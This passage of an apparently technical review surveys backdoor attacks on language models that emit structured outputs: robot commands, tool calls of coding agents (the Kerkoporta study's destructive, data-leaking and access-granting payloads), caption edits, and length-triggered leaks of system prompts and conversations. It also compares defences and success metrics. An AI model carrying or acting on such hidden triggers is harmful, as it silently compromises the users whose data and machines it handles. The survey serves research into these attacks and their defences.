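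Their success rule is weaker than the left-turn rule. They counted an attack as successful if the simulated robot failed to leave a room within four minutes. Even without the trigger, robots in some configurations failed once or twice in ten trials, so some of the apparent successes could have been ordinary failures.

### A second model checks each command

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tested a defence in which a second language model compares each command with the user's original request before the node publishes it, and blocks the command if the two conflict. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a similar check in which the agent's own model makes the comparison.

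| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | About 83% | About 20% |
| Time from request to movement | Under 1 second | 8 to 9 seconds |

Accuracy on clean requests hardly changed, so the second model rarely blocked a legitimate command. But about one attack in five still got through, which is surprising because the command is for a different motion from the one the user requested. One possible reason is that a velocity command may indicate the direction of a turn by the sign of a number, so the second model has to know which sign means left.

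The delay is a serious drawback. A car moving at half a metre per second would travel at least four metres while its next command waited for approval. Some controllers limit this risk by stopping the robot after each short movement. Turtlesim does so when a user steers with the arrow keys, because a real robot should not keep going if its operator loses the connection. But such a robot would stand still for eight or nine seconds between commands.

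The latency figures also leave out the DeepSeek model because its response times varied widely after fine-tuning, so a builder who used it could face a less predictable delay. Because the robot has only four motions, a small classifier could probably compare the request with the command much faster than a second language model, though the classifier would be harder to build for a robot with many kinds of command.

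Comparing a command with a request also can't establish that the command is safe. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is harmless in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff. The second model can catch a left turn that nobody requested, but it has no information about the robot's surroundings, so it would approve a requested forward movement that ends in a collision.

### Commands with more parts

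A richer command might have fields for a destination, a speed and a duration. For example, a user might tell a warehouse robot to drive slowly to the loading bay. The table shows three payloads that would be possible with such a robot.

| Payload | What the robot does | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | Turns left | One command to repeat |
| Changed value | Drives to the loading bay at full speed | The correct command, with one value replaced |
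| Changed destination | Drives slowly towards the nearest person | Where that person is in the current scene |

Only the fixed command resembles the left-turn attack. The changed value would test whether the model can edit one field and keep the others correct. It would also be a harder test for the second model, because the destination still matches the request. The success rule would have to check every field. Otherwise, a command with the attacker's speed and a wrong destination would count as a success, much as TrojanSQL counted a wrong query as a success if it contained the right payload.

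In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) test an attack similar to changing the destination. They fine-tuned a planner that uses a map, a list of objects seen and foot sensor readings to choose the next waypoint for a simulated four-legged robot. The trigger is the pattern of foot contacts from walking over a patch of small stones. The payload is a waypoint towards a blue cylinder that stands in for a person. This waypoint depends on where the robot and the cylinder are, so the model can't memorise one command.

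The tests also separate two kinds of untriggered input, with 80 samples of each. The near-trigger samples contain irregular foot pressure from causes other than the trigger, such as bumping into a wall.

| Test samples | Planner behaved as the attacker intended |
|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | 98.75% stayed harmless |
| Near-trigger | 92.50% stayed harmless |
| Stones underfoot | 76.25% headed for the cylinder |

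The false-trigger rate was therefore 1.25% in ordinary walking and 7.5% after a bump, a difference that a single clean score would not show. A comparable test for the left-turn attack would use phrases such as "robot" or "toy car". The 76.25% figure is for single decisions on recorded data. A robot crossing the stones makes several decisions in a row, so its chance of heading for the cylinder at some point could be higher. The researchers ran the full simulation only as a demonstration and give no success rate for it. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the harder payload, because the noisy trigger and the small number of distinct poisoned samples (124) may also have contributed.

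Longer outputs are not necessarily harder to poison. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) attacked planners that write a list of steps for a household robot, and gave an output full marks only if it contained every malicious step. With a poison ratio of 0.1, the attack success rate was 97.3% to 100% across seven models. But the malicious steps were fixed in advance, so the model could memorise them. With ten hand-picked triggers, unrelated words in the same position set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time. Triggers chosen by optimisation reduced this to 2.5%.

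The hardest payload so far is a whole task that the robot must complete while reacting to what it sees. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that produce arm movements directly from camera images and an instruction, with no JSON in between. A triggered robot might pick up a cup when the user had asked for a bowl. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, one model completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered trials on a set of simulated tasks, and the user's task in 95.2% of clean trials.

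Two earlier attacks reached only 7.6% and 14.8% on the same tasks with the same share of poison. The new method does better because it adjusts the trigger object's appearance and keeps the clean and poisoned updates separate during training. Someone who only contributes data to another developer's robot can't do either, so the 1% figure applies to an attacker who trains the model and then gives it away.

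## Changing the tool calls of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands on the user's computer. The robot in the left-turn study received one command per request, whereas a coding agent may make dozens of tool calls, choosing each one after seeing the results of the previous ones. This gives an attacker more places to put a trigger.

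### The agent loop

A harness is the software that connects the model to the computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness in OpenAI's Codex works. The harness first assembles a context containing standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a schema that names its arguments. For example, the schema for running a shell command has fields for the command, the folder and a time limit, and only the command is required.

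The model reads the context and either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or emits a tool call. If it emits a call, the harness executes it, adds the call and its result to the context, and queries the model again. In the notation of Syros and colleagues, step k of this loop is

$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the context, $f_\theta$ is the model, $a_k$ is its tool call, E executes the call, $o_k$ is the result, and ⊕ means "add to the end".

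Suppose a user asks a backdoored agent how the tests in a project are organised.

| Step | What the model does | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a list of files | The file names, one of which contains the trigger |
| 2 | Opens a test file and also makes the attacker's call | The text of the file and the result of the attacker's call |
| 3 | Tells the user how the tests are organised | Nothing, because the turn is over |

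The trigger arrived in the result of step 1, not in anything the user typed, and it stays in the context for every later step unless the harness shortens a long conversation. An attacker could plant it in any file that the agent is likely to list or read, such as one in a public code library.

A prompt injection can arrive the same way, but clearing the context removes it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a backdoor remains because it is in the model's weights.

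The same paper lists five conditions for stealing data through an agent. The agent must have access to a secret, the trigger must appear, the agent must have the authority to act, the data must have a route out of the computer, and someone must be able to receive it. A backdoored model on a computer with no network connection lacks a route out, however reliably it responds to the trigger. Many coding agents have access to secrets and the authority to act by default, because harnesses often run with the user's privileges.

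### The first studies, with actions written as text

Two studies from 2024 were among the first to backdoor agents. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to run operating-system commands, browse the web and shop online. A trigger in the user's request made the operating-system agent download a malicious program. The other two triggers were in the agent's surroundings. The web agent clicked a hidden button when a page contained it, and the shopping agent bought a particular product when it appeared in the shop.

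The attack success rate (ASR) was between 85% and 100% for every combination of model, job and fine-tuning method, and no agent produced the payload on clean inputs. The test sets were probably small, since every operating-system result is a multiple of 5%. The poison rate is unclear because the text gives it as 50% of the training data, but a later table lists the same results for one model at a rate of 100%.

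Results were mixed at lower poisoning rates. At 20%, the attack still reached an ASR of 100% on all three tasks with one fine-tuning method. With the other, the ASR was 91% for browsing, 86% for shopping and only 35% for operating-system commands.

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compared two places for the trigger in a backdoor attack on a shopping agent with 7 billion parameters. In the first attack, the trigger was in the user's request, and asking for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas products. In the second, the trigger was in the search results, so the agent searched normally but bought Adidas sneakers whenever they appeared.

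| Poisoned examples | ASR, trigger in the request | ASR, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Fifty examples made up 2.6% of all the training data and 12.5% of the shopping data. The second column starts above zero because an unpoisoned agent sometimes chooses Adidas. The researchers conclude that it is harder for a model to react to a trigger in a result than to one in a request. But the two payloads also differ, since one changes what the agent searches for and the other changes which product it picks.

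A third attack trained an agent to prefer one translation service over two others. The agent still completed its translation tasks about as well as before. This amounts to changing only the tool's name in the tool call. A user who checks only the translation would have no reason to suspect anything, even if the attacker ran the service and read every document.

In both studies the model wrote its actions as text, and the program running it (the harness) searched that text for commands in a particular layout. Syros and colleagues argue that this ties a backdoor to one harness, because another may expect a different layout. Modern harnesses use native tool calls, in which the model fills in a structured object that follows a published schema. The model still generates this object token by token, so the change may barely affect what the model has to learn. It matters more to the attacker, because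 many harnesses can now accept the same model's calls.

### A payload that the harness accepts

In November 2026, Syros and colleagues tested a backdoor of this kind, which they call Kerkoporta. They used two open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, both small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The payload was a valid tool call that destroyed the user's work (a loss of availability), leaked data (confidentiality) or gave the attacker access to the machine (integrity).

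An attack counted as successful only if the harness executed the call and the call had its intended effect, which is a stricter test than counting every payload the model emits. The poison rate was 25% or 50% of the clean data. The researchers collected about 2,400 solved coding tasks for training, so a 50% rate would mean about 1,200 poisoned examples. The training mixture also contained extra unpoisoned examples, so the poisoned share of the whole mixture was lower than these rates.

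They tested each model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The familiar tasks were new to the model but came from the same collection as its training tasks. The unfamiliar tasks used five public code repositories, each with a harmless request such as summarising the project. In these repositories, the trigger was in a file's name or text. The table shows the ASR in Claude Code, the Anthropic harness the researchers had used to produce the training examples.

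| Model and effect | Familiar, 25% poison | Unfamiliar, 25% poison | Familiar, 50% poison | Unfamiliar, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, availability | 95.3% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| 4B, confidentiality | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| 4B, integrity | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| 9B, availability | 100% | 49.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
| 9B, confidentiality | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
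| 9B, integrity | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

Doubling the poisoning rate from 25% made no consistent difference on familiar tasks, but it raised the ASR on unfamiliar repositories by between 21 and 62 percentage points. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore have made 25% look sufficient. The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to backdoor.

The averages for unfamiliar repositories combine very different results. At 25% poison, the 4-billion-parameter model never produced any of the three effects in one repository, but the attack succeeded in at least 90% of runs in another. In two of the repositories the agent encountered the trigger by reading a file, yet the ASR for the availability payload was 0% in one and 100% in the other, so the trigger's location does not explain the differences. With only five repositories, replacing one could change an average by up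 to 20 percentage points.

The ASR also leaves out runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger, which were 1% to 10% of runs, depending on the model, effect and poison rate. For the 94.8% result in the table, the payload worked in 85 of the 100 runs. An attacker would care about the lower figure, because the backdoor can't activate if the agent doesn't open the right file.

The false-trigger rate was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, effect and poison rate. The exception was the 9-billion-parameter model with the integrity payload at a 50% poison rate. Its false-trigger rate averaged 5% because it produced the payload in a quarter of the clean runs in one repository.

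### Moving the model to another harness

Because people who download a model may use different harnesses, Syros and colleagues also ran models poisoned at 50% in Pi, an open-source harness, and Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex. Neither harness was used in the poisoned examples.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

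Pi's tool for running shell commands resembles Claude Code's. Codex CLI's tool has a different name and expects the command in a different form, which probably explains the larger drop. The model has learned to produce a particular structure as well as a particular action. When it did emit the payload in another harness, the command was almost always correct, so it failed mainly by emitting no payload.

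A standard tool format therefore makes a backdoor only partly portable between harnesses, because each harness has its own tools and instructions that the payload must fit.

The researchers also made a backdoor that worked in only one harness. It required both the usual trigger and a tool that only Claude Code offers. With both present, the ASR was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It fell to zero for both when the researchers removed the tool from Claude Code or ran the models in Pi. Someone who tests a downloaded model in one harness and then uses it in another could miss such a backdoor even if the test included the trigger.

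### Reasoning that mentions the trigger

Both models write out their reasoning before they act. In the main attack, the poisoned training examples included reasoning that mentioned the trigger and the payload. Syros and colleagues repeated the confidentiality attack at a 50% poisoning rate without these mentions.

| Model and test | With the remarks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, familiar tasks | 85.9% | 1.6% |
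| 4B, unfamiliar repositories | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9B, familiar tasks | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| 9B, unfamiliar repositories | 84.1% | 0.0% |

An unfamiliar repository fills the context with text unlike anything in the poisoned examples. The remarks may help the backdoor work there because, once the model has written that it has seen the trigger, the words just before the tool call are the same as in training. Poisoning only the command was not enough, at least in new repositories, and in the robot study, poisoning only the plain-language step did not reliably change the command.

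An agent with this backdoor tends to mention the trigger in its reasoning, so defenders can look for it there. This helps only if a person or a program reads the reasoning before the harness executes the call. Users who let an agent work alone for an hour are unlikely to read it in time.

It would also be risky to treat the absence of these remarks as proof of safety. The larger model still had an ASR of 60.9% on familiar tasks without them, and Syros and colleagues suggest that even larger models may need them less. The experiment covers one payload and two small models from the same family.

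### Better benchmark scores with the backdoor intact

Poisoning made both models worse at ordinary coding, which could have put off potential users. Syros and colleagues then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning, using only benign tasks. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the model is updated to make the better attempts more likely.

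The table gives average scores out of 100 on two benchmarks, one made up of tasks in a computer terminal and the other of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. The ASR was measured with the confidentiality payload in unfamiliar repositories.

| Model | Terminal tasks | Software problems | Software problems, without timeouts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, unpoisoned | 31.0 | 42.9 | 51.8 | – |
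| 4B, poisoned | 24.1 | 38.1 | 49.7 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 96.2% |
| 9B, unpoisoned | 40.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 | – |
| 9B, poisoned | 35.8 | 47.4 | 56.9 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 57.9 | 83.8% |

The smaller model recovered most of its score on software problems and beat the unpoisoned model on terminal tasks. The larger one recovered only if runs that timed out are excluded. Counting those runs, it stayed seven points below the unpoisoned model on software problems. A user would count a timeout as a failure, so the claim that the training restored performance is much better supported for the smaller model.

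The unpoisoned models do not appear to have had the same extra training, so the smaller poisoned model's lead on terminal tasks may reflect a gain that reinforcement learning would give any model. A clean model with the same training might do even better. The lead could still persuade people to download the poisoned version.

The backdoor probably survived because the trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never produced the payload and was never penalized for it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) reports the same result for a customer-service agent that uses tools. Three passes of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the agent's success rate from 35.4% to 45.3% but barely changed the ASR, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

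Fine-tuning the poisoned agents on clean data did not help much either. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the attack success rate was still at least 90% in every case.

Training that targets backdoors has worked better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a second backdoor with a known trigger to a poisoned agent, then trained the agent to ignore that trigger. Adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After both steps, the original's ASR fell below 5% in 35 of 40 cases, although the defender's training never used the original trigger. The researchers built all the backdoors by similar methods on one 8-billion-parameter model, so the procedure may work less well against backdoors built differently.

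### How demanding the attack is

Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chat models. Their attack needed poisoned reasoning, a high poison rate and a second stage of training to repair the damage. But they did not test any rate below 25%, which was enough for familiar tasks. Their results show that high rates help a backdoor work in new repositories, but not how little poison a less ambitious attack would need.

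Other experiments suggest that simpler agents need far less poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues reached an ASR of 97.1% on the customer-service agent with 100 poisoned examples, equal to 2.5% of the clean data. The ASR was 1.0% with 80 examples and zero with 40. The training and test tasks came from the same online shop, so the fairest comparison is with the familiar tasks in the coding study.

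The amount of poisoned data an attacker can usefully add also has an upper limit. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the backdoor started to appear without its trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Among models that had learned the backdoor, 31 of 36 had a false-trigger rate of 2% or less when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

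A 50% poison rate is little obstacle to someone who trains and publishes a model, because nobody else checks the training data. But it would stop most attackers who can only contribute data to another developer's model. A company might overlook 100 bad examples from a contractor, but 1,200 among a few thousand would be much harder to miss.

An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a stronger one at work. Boisvert and colleagues put a prompt injection in the output of a tool that the stronger agent used, so that 5% of the training set consisted of recordings in which that agent leaked personal data. The small agent followed the same injection in 17% of cases before training and in every case afterwards. The trigger was the injected instruction itself, which is easier to spot than an odd file name.

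Someone who can alter a finished model's weights can implant a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the researchers implanted a working agent backdoor by changing fewer than ten artificial neurons, and that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

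## How triggers are linked to the part of the output they change

The table compares how the main attacks in the six cases select the part of the output to change.

| Output | Where the trigger sits | What selects the changed part | Payload | What makes it valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity tags | Beside a name, or anywhere in the text | The name next to the trigger, or every name of one type | Correct tags with a different type | The B and I tags of a name agree |
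| Answer span | In the question or passage | Nothing, because the whole answer changes | Usually fixed text | The answer appears in the passage |
| Translation or summary | A name, phrase or odd letters in the source text | The trigger's own position, or nothing if the whole tone changes | A fixed word or sentence, or a slant that depends on the article | No formal rule, but it must read fluently |
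| Database query | In the question | The condition in the correct query | The correct query with an addition | The database can run it |
| Robot command | In the request | Nothing, because the whole command changes | One fixed command | The robot's software can read it |
| Tool call | In a request, file or tool result | The step at which the trigger appears | Usually one fixed call | It fits the harness's schema |

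An attack with a fixed payload, such as the left turn in *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) or the complete SQL commands in *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022), needs no rule for choosing which part of the output to change. When the trigger is itself the name to mislabel, as in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, it already determines which label changes.

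The six cases also differ in their models, training data and criteria for success, so comparing their success rates would not show which kind of link is easiest to learn. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more useful for that.

### Selecting a word by what the output says

A backdoor can also select its target by content, changing a particular word wherever the correct output contains it. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, tested this on models that describe images. The trigger was a small logo in the corner of the image. If s is the word to replace and t is its replacement, the payload map is

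$$\pi(y) = \begin{cases} y \text{ with } s \text{ replaced by } t & \text{if } y \text{ contains } s, \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, the logo makes the model write "cat" where it would have written "dog", but a picture with the logo and no dog should still get its normal description. The attacker controls the training. The researchers put the logo on 1,000 images whose descriptions contained the word to be replaced. They also put it on 1,000 random images and left those descriptions unaltered, so that the model would not write "cat" whenever the logo appeared. In a second attack, the logo made the model add a fixed text, such as a web address, to any description.

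The table gives averages over five word pairs or five added texts for LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Edit | Task | Attack success rate (ASR) | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | Describe an image | 97.4% | 0.739 |
| Replace a word | Answer a question about an image | 65.2% | 0.769 |
| Add a text | Describe an image | 99.6% | 0.795 |
| Add a text | Answer a question about an image | 28.2% | 0.913 |

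Yuan and colleagues attribute the low success of added text in question answering to the answers being short. The training examples were also all long descriptions, so short answers were an unfamiliar format.

The similarity column compares what the backdoored model writes about an image with and without the logo. The score is meant to show that the rest of the text stays the same, but it doesn't count unchanged words. In the dog-to-cat attack the score was 0.761. When the researchers removed the backdoor examples from training, it was 0.915, so the logo alone accounts for only part of the difference between the two texts. Replacing "dog" with "cat" must also lower the score somewhat, but the published examples suggest that other parts of the text change too. In two of the five examples of added text for a picture of sliced carrots, the model described oranges instead.

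A high score can also be misleading. When Yuan and colleagues left out the part of training that preserves normal behaviour, the model wrote "cat" for 90% of dog images without the logo. The similarity still rose to 0.872, probably because both descriptions now contained the same wrong word. The 0.913 in the last row of the table is probably high because most of those attacks failed and left the answer unchanged.

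BadToken is therefore good evidence that a model can find a word by its content and replace it, but weak evidence that it can leave the rest of the output unchanged. The main tests also used only images whose reference text contained the source word, so they do not show how often the logo altered a description that should have stayed the same. A query or a JSON command would allow a stricter test, because a program can compare every field with its correct value.

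The choice of replacement was flexible. One model learned three triggers for the word "dog", which changed it to "cat" in 99% of cases, "wolf" in 89% and "pig" in 95%. An unrelated replacement, "desk", worked 97% of the time in a separate test.

### The model may learn a different trigger from the one intended

The attacker chooses the trigger text, but training determines which features of it the model responds to. Lelle tested this with the backdoored prompt filter, whose output is a single label. The trigger was a phrase placed before the prompt that began with "per" and cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle tried 42 different openings, including citations of other RFCs, other standards and random rare phrases.

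The table gives the share of malicious prompts that the filter let through. Each model's training data included 25 poisoned examples. The Llama figures are averages over two of the three adapters. The third is excluded because it learned the backdoor poorly and let through only about 30% of malicious prompts even with the exact trigger.

| Opening | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
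|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 94% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 24% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 20% | 46% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 21% |

Qwen had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. It responded less often to citations of other standards bodies, even when they had the same form. The contrast was sharper with 50 poisoned examples, when other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time and other standards 17%. With only 20, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFCs 26%, so adding poisoned examples made the backdoor broader as well as stronger.

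Llama learned a different trigger from the same data. Openings that began with the letters "per" activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, while other openings activated it 6% to 10% of the time. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked, because Llama's tokenizer splits off "per" as the first token. An attacker who chose the RFC citation because it is rare would therefore have ended up with the common word "per" as the trigger.

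A longer trigger made of ordinary words gave a third result on Qwen. The backdoor still activated when the phrase changed slightly, but not on any other category of opening. How far a trigger generalises therefore depends on both the phrase and the model, and an attacker would have to test it after training.

Structural changes to code seem to be much less precise triggers than words. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned 61 versions, by their count, of a small model that writes Python. The models generated functions, and the payload was a fixed malicious line somewhere inside the function. Three triggers were comments, and five were harmless changes to the code, such as renaming a variable. Separate models learned the comment triggers and the code-change triggers, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

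| | Comments | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the line paired with the trigger | 89.3% | 29.2% |
| Wrote a line paired with another trigger | 0.3% | 23.4% |
| Wrote a malicious line with no trigger | 2.0% | 17.5% |

The second row overstates the confusion between code changes, because the five triggers shared three payloads. When two triggers have the same payload, a correct response to one also counts as a response to the other.

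The researchers therefore also trained models on one code change each. A model trained only on renamed variables responded to that trigger 58% of the time and to the other four code changes 42% to 50% of the time. They conclude that such models learn to react to unusual code in general, but they give no false-trigger rate for the single-trigger models. If those models often add the malicious line to ordinary code too, the triggers don't explain all of the apparent generalisation.

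### Input length as a trigger

A trigger doesn't have to be a particular piece of text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger, so the backdoor activates once the input reaches a certain number of tokens. Reese and colleagues note that TrojAI never tried a trigger that changes the whole text.

Most of the tests used classification. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 96% on four models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters, although an unpoisoned model already gave the target label, one of four news topics, about 25% of the time. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average ASR of 91%.

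To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the 90-token threshold, and altered the position numbers that mark each token's place. When they added the same amount to every position, the target label appeared 24.2% of the time, about its natural rate. Doubling the distance between tokens raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling the distance raised it to 100%. The backdoor therefore responds to how far apart the tokens appear to be, which normally increases with length.

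This makes the boundary gradual. In a test with a threshold of 64 tokens, where the payload was to reveal the system prompt, the attack worked 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. The system prompts were new to the model, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt it was given rather than repeat one from training.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to write a tool call that emails the user's conversation to the attacker. The function name stays the same, but the message has to contain the current conversation.

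| Length of conversation | Trials | Correct tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The user activates this backdoor by continuing to talk. The result is less solid than the classification results, since the last row represents 24 successes in 32 trials. Also, a call counted as correct if the first 30 tokens of the message matched the conversation, even if the rest was wrong. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and do not assume that a harness would execute every call.

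Length can trigger a backdoor, but it cannot mark a specific name or field to change the way an adjacent word can. A learned rule, such as "copy the system prompt", has to determine which part of the output changes.

### Rare triggers and common ones

The more often a trigger occurs, the more likely it is to activate the backdoor by accident, but a rare trigger looks odd.

If a trigger appears in a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that at least one of n test inputs contains it is

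$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The table applies this to three triggers from the earlier cases, using their frequencies in Wikipedia passages or in a dataset of chart requests.

| Trigger | Share of ordinary inputs | Chance of appearing in 1,000 tests | Expected appearances in a million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "playfully" in a passage | About 0.01% | 10% | 100 |
| "Using" at the start of a request | 0.009% | 9% | 90 |
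| "A" at the start of a request | 5.9% | Almost 100% | 59,000 |

An attacker who wants to activate the backdoor personally would prefer the rarer triggers, which testers probably won't encounter in a test of this size. An attacker who wants ordinary users to activate it needs a common trigger, which testers will also encounter, though they may not notice a subtle payload such as a plausible but wrong number. The false-trigger rate does not include these accidental activations, because it covers only inputs without the trigger.

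The trigger in the translation attack by Chen and colleagues is a person's name, which falls between the two. The name looks natural in a sentence, but anyone translating a text that mentions the person would unintentionally activate the backdoor.

Common triggers have another drawback for an attacker who controls only part of the training data, because the clean examples will also contain the trigger, paired with correct outputs. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to their training data, the ASR fell to 78.1% for a backdoor triggered by one exact length, but only to 94.9% for one triggered by any length above a threshold. The second backdoor probably held up better because the poisoned examples covered many lengths.

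Requiring two features at once can make accidental activation rarer. If 5% of inputs contain one feature and 2% contain another, and the two are unrelated, 0.1% contain both. Wen and colleagues tried this with a rare word and a minimum length. At first the model often responded to the word alone, even in short inputs. It learned to require both features only when the training data included many harmless examples just below the length threshold. They did not test two common features, which would be harder to notice.

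Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, do not insert a trigger. They add correctly labelled sentences to the training data that cause the classifier to mislabel certain test inputs. This method would be hard to adapt to a query or a tool call, because the training outputs would have to be correct and so could not contain the attacker's command.

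### Untested combinations

None of these studies pairs a whole-text trigger, such as length, with a change to one field of a query or command. Wen and colleagues used labels, copied prompts and complete tool calls as payloads. An attack in which a length trigger changed only the recipient of an email the user had asked for would be harder to notice than one that sent an extra email.

Local triggers are also largely untested outside entity tagging. A query can have two conditions and a robot command two destinations, but the SQL and robot attacks did not use a trigger's position to choose between them. For coding agents, Syros and colleagues made the model issue the attacker's own call rather than changing one argument of a call it was already going to make. The closest test used a shopping agent that bought a different brand of shoe, but the agent wrote its actions as text instead of filling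 in a schema.

Lelle's experiment would also be worth repeating with a structured output. A filter can only pass or block a prompt, but a text-to-SQL model that sees an inexact version of its trigger might produce half the payload. If that makes the query malformed, a loosely learned trigger could cause visible errors instead of silent ones.

Existing comparisons of triggers often change the payload too, as in the chart attacks, so a difference in success could be due to either. The most informative experiment would be to train the same model on the same data with every combination of two triggers and two payloads.

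## Measuring whether an attack succeeded

The attack success rates (ASRs) of the six cases do not all measure the same thing. An output with several parts can partly match what the attacker wanted, and researchers have to decide whether a partial match counts as a success. Even a single study may use several rules. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses the term ASR for all its backdoors, but depending on the backdoor, an attack succeeds if a safety classifier flags the answer, the model explicitly refuses, the model gives a wrong label, or the output follows a target format.

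### Six success rules

Let t be the attacker's target and o the model's output on a triggered input. The success function F in the general ASR formula usually takes one of six forms.

| Rule | Value of F | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if o = t | "Paris France" fails when the target is "Paris" |
| Containment | 1 if t appears anywhere in o | "It isn't Paris" succeeds |
| Token or entity F1 | 2c / (n_o + n_t) | An output can get credit for parts that the attacker never changed |
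| Property | 1 if s(o) ≥ θ | The scoring model makes mistakes |
| Valid under the schema | 1 if o contains the payload and o ⊨ Ω | A valid command may still do nothing harmful |
| Executed with the intended effect | 1 if E(o) has that effect | Researchers have to run the payload safely |

In the F1 row, n_o and n_t are the numbers of tokens in the output and the target, and c is the number they share. Precision is c/n_o and recall is c/n_t, and their harmonic mean simplifies to the formula shown. Entity F1 uses the same formula, with counts of entities instead of tokens. In the other rows, s is another model's score for the output, θ is a threshold, o ⊨ Ω means the output obeys the schema Ω, and E(o) is the result of executing the output.

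### One model with three success rates

Suppose the target answer is "Paris" and a backdoored model receives 100 triggered questions.

| Output | Questions | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris France | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No word in common with the target | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result for the model | 100 | 60% | 90% | 0.80 |

"Paris France" has two tokens and shares one with the target, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. The mean F1 is (60 × 1 + 30 × 2/3) / 100 = 0.80.

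Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the threshold and whether it applies to the model's overall score or to each answer. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round accepted a poisoned model only if its F1 on triggered inputs was above 0.75. The model in the table would pass. But if the threshold applied to each answer separately, every "Paris France" answer would fail, and the ASR would be 60%. A later TrojAI round on large language models required an ASR above 0.95 for every trigger in a model, so the two rounds defined "successfully poisoned" differently.

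Mean F1 also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The question-answering models that missed the threshold mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. A score of 0.4 could come from a model that answers "Paris" 40% of the time and is otherwise unaffected, or from one that always gives a four-word answer containing "Paris".

F1 is even more misleading when the payload is a small edit. In the earlier example, the attacker wants to relabel Acme and leave two other names alone. A tagger that is unaffected by the trigger and returns the correct tags still matches two of the attacker's three entities, so it scores 2/3 even though the attack had no effect. With 20 names in the text, it would score 0.95. For an edit, a better metric scores only the part the attacker wanted to change.

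### When the model uses its own words

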